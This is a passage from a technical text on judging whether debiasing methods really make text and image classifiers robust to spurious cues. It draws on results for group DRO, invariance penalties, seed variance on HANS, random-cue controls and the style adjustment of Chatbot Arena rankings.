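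On CivilComments, rescaling raised the worst-group accuracy of ordinary training from 54.5% to 65.5%. Group DRO, which trains the classifier to reduce the loss of its worst group, reached 67.7% without rescaling and 68.8% with it. Its lead over ordinary training therefore shrank from 13 points to about three when both were rescaled. These figures slightly overstate the benefit of rescaling, because Seo and Han chose the constants separately for each measure. The 92.5% average accuracy they report for rescaled ordinary training comes from a different classifier than the 65.5% worst-group accuracy.

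They also propose a score called robust coverage, which summarizes performance across the whole range of operating points. For each level of average accuracy, it takes the highest worst-group accuracy that rescaling can reach while keeping average accuracy at or above that level, then averages the results. This score can reverse a ranking. On photographs of faces, a method called JTT, which trains a second time with more weight on the examples it first got wrong, had a worst-group accuracy of 75.1%, compared with 34.5% for ordinary training. After rescaling, both reached about 83%, and JTT's coverage was lower, at 77.3% compared with 83.0%. On CivilComments, coverage was 60.6% for group DRO and 57.2% for ordinary training, but ordinary training's coverage varied by 5.1 points across three runs, so these results don't show which is better.

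### Less sensitive to a name, and less accurate

A classifier can depend less on a cue and still be worse at its task. One example is the debiased classifier from the first section, which was trained on film reviews with added actors' names, using invariant risk minimisation with a strong penalty. The penalty reduced the classifier's dependence on the names, cutting the accuracy gap between reviews with a helpful name and reviews with a misleading one from 29.6 points to 5.5.

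Yet the penalised classifier is more accurate only below the 40% agreement worked out there. With two equally common labels, the name then points to the wrong label more often than the right one. The penalised classifier is less accurate on reviews without an added name, where the shortcut gives neither classifier an advantage. This suggests that the penalty suppressed some useful information along with the names.

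The invariance is also weaker than it looks. Grunenwald and colleagues measured separately for negative and positive reviews how many points of accuracy the classifier loses when a misleading name appears. The last column averages the two absolute changes.

| Penalty | Accuracy, all versions pooled | Loss on negative reviews | Loss on positive reviews | Average loss | Average size of change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
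| None | 73.9 | 22.1 | 15.1 | 18.6 | 18.6 |
| 10 | 74.5 | 17.9 | 11.4 | 14.6 | 14.6 |
| 50 | 73.2 | 13.4 | 3.1 | 8.2 | 8.2 |
| 75 | 72.6 | 12.4 | −0.1 | 6.1 | 6.3 |
| 100 | 70.4 | 14.8 | −5.1 | 4.9 | 10.0 |

The average loss is smallest at a penalty of 100, but only because a loss on negative reviews and a gain on positive ones partly cancel. The absolute effect of misleading names is larger at 100 than at 50 or 75. Grunenwald and colleagues call the response on positive reviews "sign-inverted" and suggest that the two names may have had unequal associations before training.

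The heavily penalised classifier may treat any added actor's name as a mildly good sign, which would mean it has replaced one cue with another. This explanation fits the figures equally well, since Morgan Freeman's name caused some negative reviews to be classified as positive, and Adam Sandler's name also made positive reviews more likely to be classified as positive. Inserting the name of an actor who was not associated with either label in training would test this.

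A mild penalty of 10 looks safest here. It reduced the effect of a misleading name by about a fifth, and pooled accuracy was 0.6 points higher than with ordinary training, a difference within the variation between runs. When a quarter of the training reviews contained one of the names, a penalty of 50 was the best compromise, so the right setting depends on how common the cue is.

Unchanged accuracy on both labels would not prove invariance, because as many predictions might change from wrong to right as from right to wrong. It is better to count every prediction that changes.

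### Other seeds and meaningless cues

A gain can also come from luck. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, trained BERT on MNLI 100 times, changing only the order of the examples and the starting weights of the final layer. Accuracy on MNLI stayed between 83.6% and 84.8%, and two runs gave the same answer on 93.1% of the pairs on average. But on HANS, accuracy ranged from 5% to 55% in one of the six main categories, where the second sentence uses only words from the first, in a new arrangement, and isn't entailed by it. For pairs that swap subject and object, such as "the doctor visited the lawyer" and "the lawyer visited the doctor", accuracy ranged from 0% to 66.2%.

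*Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes later work on the same 100 models, which found that the runs that did well on such pairs and the runs that failed lie in separate basins of the loss landscape. Training therefore settles into one of at least two solutions. An average over seeds may not describe any actual model, so a developer should look at the individual runs as well.

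The spread of scores between runs determines how many runs a comparison needs. Mendelson and Belinkov's ordinary classifiers, from the previous section, averaged 38.9% on conflicting pairs, with a standard deviation of 18.8 points over five runs. If such scores follow a bell curve, two runs of the same code would differ by about 21 points on average. Their confidence-regularised classifiers scored 14.3 points higher, with a standard deviation of 14.2. The standard error of that difference is about 10.5 points, so even five runs of each method aren't enough to tell whether the gain is real. More test pairs would not help, because the uncertainty comes from training. By contrast, Utama and colleagues found an eight-point gain for product of experts on the whole of HANS, which is more than six times its standard error.

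Repeated runs can show that a method helps, but not that it helps for the reason its designers give. A good way to test that reason is to replace the cue the method relies on with a meaningless one. HINT and SCR, two methods for VQA-CP, train a model to pay attention to the parts of an image that people consider important. Their published scores on the OOD test were 46.7% and 49.5%, compared with 40.1% for an ordinary model. In *Visual Grounding Methods for VQA are Working for the Wrong Reasons!*, Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020) replaced the human judgements with random ones. Accuracy still improved, even when they drew new random regions in every pass over the data. The improvement therefore isn't good evidence that the models had learned to look in the right place.

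He, Zha and Wang (2019) ran a similar comparison on text in *Unlearn Dataset Bias in Natural Language Inference by Fitting the Residual*, using a form of product of experts. A bias-only model built to detect word overlap gave the largest gains on HANS. One that saw only the hypothesis, and so could not detect overlap, helped less, as we would expect if the method works by removing the targeted cue. But the hypothesis-only model still brought some improvement, and a researcher who tested only the overlap model would have credited the whole gain to removing overlap.

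A developer who wants to remove formality bias could run a stricter control by shuffling the bias-only model's probabilities among training texts with the same label. The method would then discount as many examples as before, but would no longer target those whose labels can be predicted from formality alone. Any gain that remains after the shuffle does not come from removing formality bias. A real effect should also grow, at least at first, as the debiasing gets stronger.

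### Edited texts and untouched data

The most direct way to count changed predictions is to edit the style of individual texts. Alavi's results for product of experts showed that such a test can lead to a different conclusion than a challenge set.

Such a test needs correct labels. Zhang and colleagues produced many of their pairs by swapping words. When five people judged each pair, a third of the swapped Quora pairs turned out to mean the same thing. If the team had skipped this step and labeled every swapped pair a non-duplicate, a perfect classifier would have been marked wrong on that third. The team kept only pairs on which at least four of the five judges agreed. Style edits carry the opposite risk, because a rewrite meant to preserve the label may change it, as some of the Shakespearean comments earlier probably did. People should therefore label the rewritten text without seeing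 the original label.

Any rewrite also changes things other than style, and a classifier may respond to those. A second rewrite that keeps the original style helps to separate their effect from the effect of style. If a classifier changes its answer on 9% of formal reviews when someone rewrites them in a casual style, and on 7% when someone rewrites them in a formal style, most of the instability has little to do with formality.

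Edited texts can't show that a classifier will do better in use, where the cue may be weaker and the subjects different. Showing that requires natural data that wasn't used to choose the method or its settings. Text researchers have broken this rule as readily as image researchers. In *End-to-End Bias Mitigation by Modelling Biases in Corpora*, Mahabadi and Henderson (2019) report gains on HANS of 4.4 points for product of experts and 7.4 for debiased focal loss. They say they followed earlier work in selecting a model on the test set, because HANS has no development set. The gains may well be real, but they are an optimistic estimate of what a developer who can't see the test in advance would get. The selection rules in the section on comparisons across many models avoid this problem.

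Natural data needs to be plentiful because conflicting examples are rare in it. An accuracy of 70% measured on 400 conflicting texts has a standard error of 2.3 percentage points. If one text in ten conflicts, the developer must label about 4,000 texts to find those 400.

### A ranking that changes while the models stay the same

Chatbot Arena shows how much can depend on the scoring alone. On this website, people compare answers from two chatbots and vote for the better one, and a Bradley–Terry model turns the votes into a ranking. In 2024 its operators asked how much of the ranking reflected style. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, describe how they added style to the formula:

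P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(β_A − β_B + γ · z)))

Here β_A and β_B are the strengths of the two chatbots, z measures how the two answers differ in style, and γ is the effect of style on votes. The features in z are length and the numbers of headers, bold passages and lists. The length feature is the difference in tokens divided by the total. Answers of 500 and 520 tokens give 0.02, while answers of 20 and 40 tokens give 0.33.

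Suppose that A beats B in 60% of votes, that A's answers are always longer by z = 0.4, and that γ is 1.5 across the whole site. A's total lead is then 0.41, but length contributes 0.60, so A's strength is 0.19 below B's. B would win about 55% of votes if the answers were equally long. Adjusting for length therefore reverses their ranking, even though the chatbots and the votes are the same.

The actual ranking changed in the same way. GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most leading models of the time, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 405B rose substantially. On difficult prompts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet moved into a tie for first. Of the style features, length had by far the largest effect.

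Li and colleagues warn that their analysis is observational. An answer may be long because it works through the reasoning, in which case the adjustment removes some real quality along with the style. Chen, Chiang and Li (2025) extended the method to emojis and emotional tone in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* and gave the same warning. The adjusted ranking therefore measures something different from the original ranking, and only approximately. To isolate the effect of length, the operators would have to vary it at random, which Li and colleagues say they hope to do.

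### What each pattern of results permits

The table assumes that a developer has debiased a classifier against one style cue and compared it with ordinary training.

| Pattern of results | Conclusion it permits |
|---|---|
| Accuracy rises on conflicting examples, with no other scores reported | None about robustness, since reversing the cue would give the same result |
| Accuracy is clearly higher on conflicting examples than on aligned ones of similar difficulty | The method has probably overcorrected, and the classifier now uses the cue in reverse |
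| One label gains, the other loses, and the threshold-free score stays the same | The operating point has moved, and the classifier is no better at telling the labels apart |
| Ordinary training matches the gain after its class scores are rescaled | A new threshold would have been enough |
| Aligned and conflicting accuracy draw level, but accuracy falls on texts without the cue | The classifier relies less on the cue but is worse at the task, so it is worth using only where the cue often misleads |
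| The average effect of the cue is near zero, but many individual predictions change | The effects cancel, and the classifier is not invariant |
| The gain is small compared with the spread across seeds | None until the developer has trained more runs |
| A random or shuffled cue brings the same gain | The training procedure helps for some reason other than removal of the cue |
| The gain appears on one challenge set and nowhere else | The classifier resists that cue in that form |
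| Fewer predictions change under style edits with human-checked labels, but accuracy on new natural data does not rise | The classifier is more stable under changes of style, without a measurable benefit in use |
| Fewer predictions change under such edits, and accuracy rises on untouched natural data across several seeds | The classifier has become more robust to this cue, and the benefit extends to data like the natural test set |
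| A ranking changes after an adjustment for style, with the same models and the same data | The new ranking answers a different question, and no model has improved |
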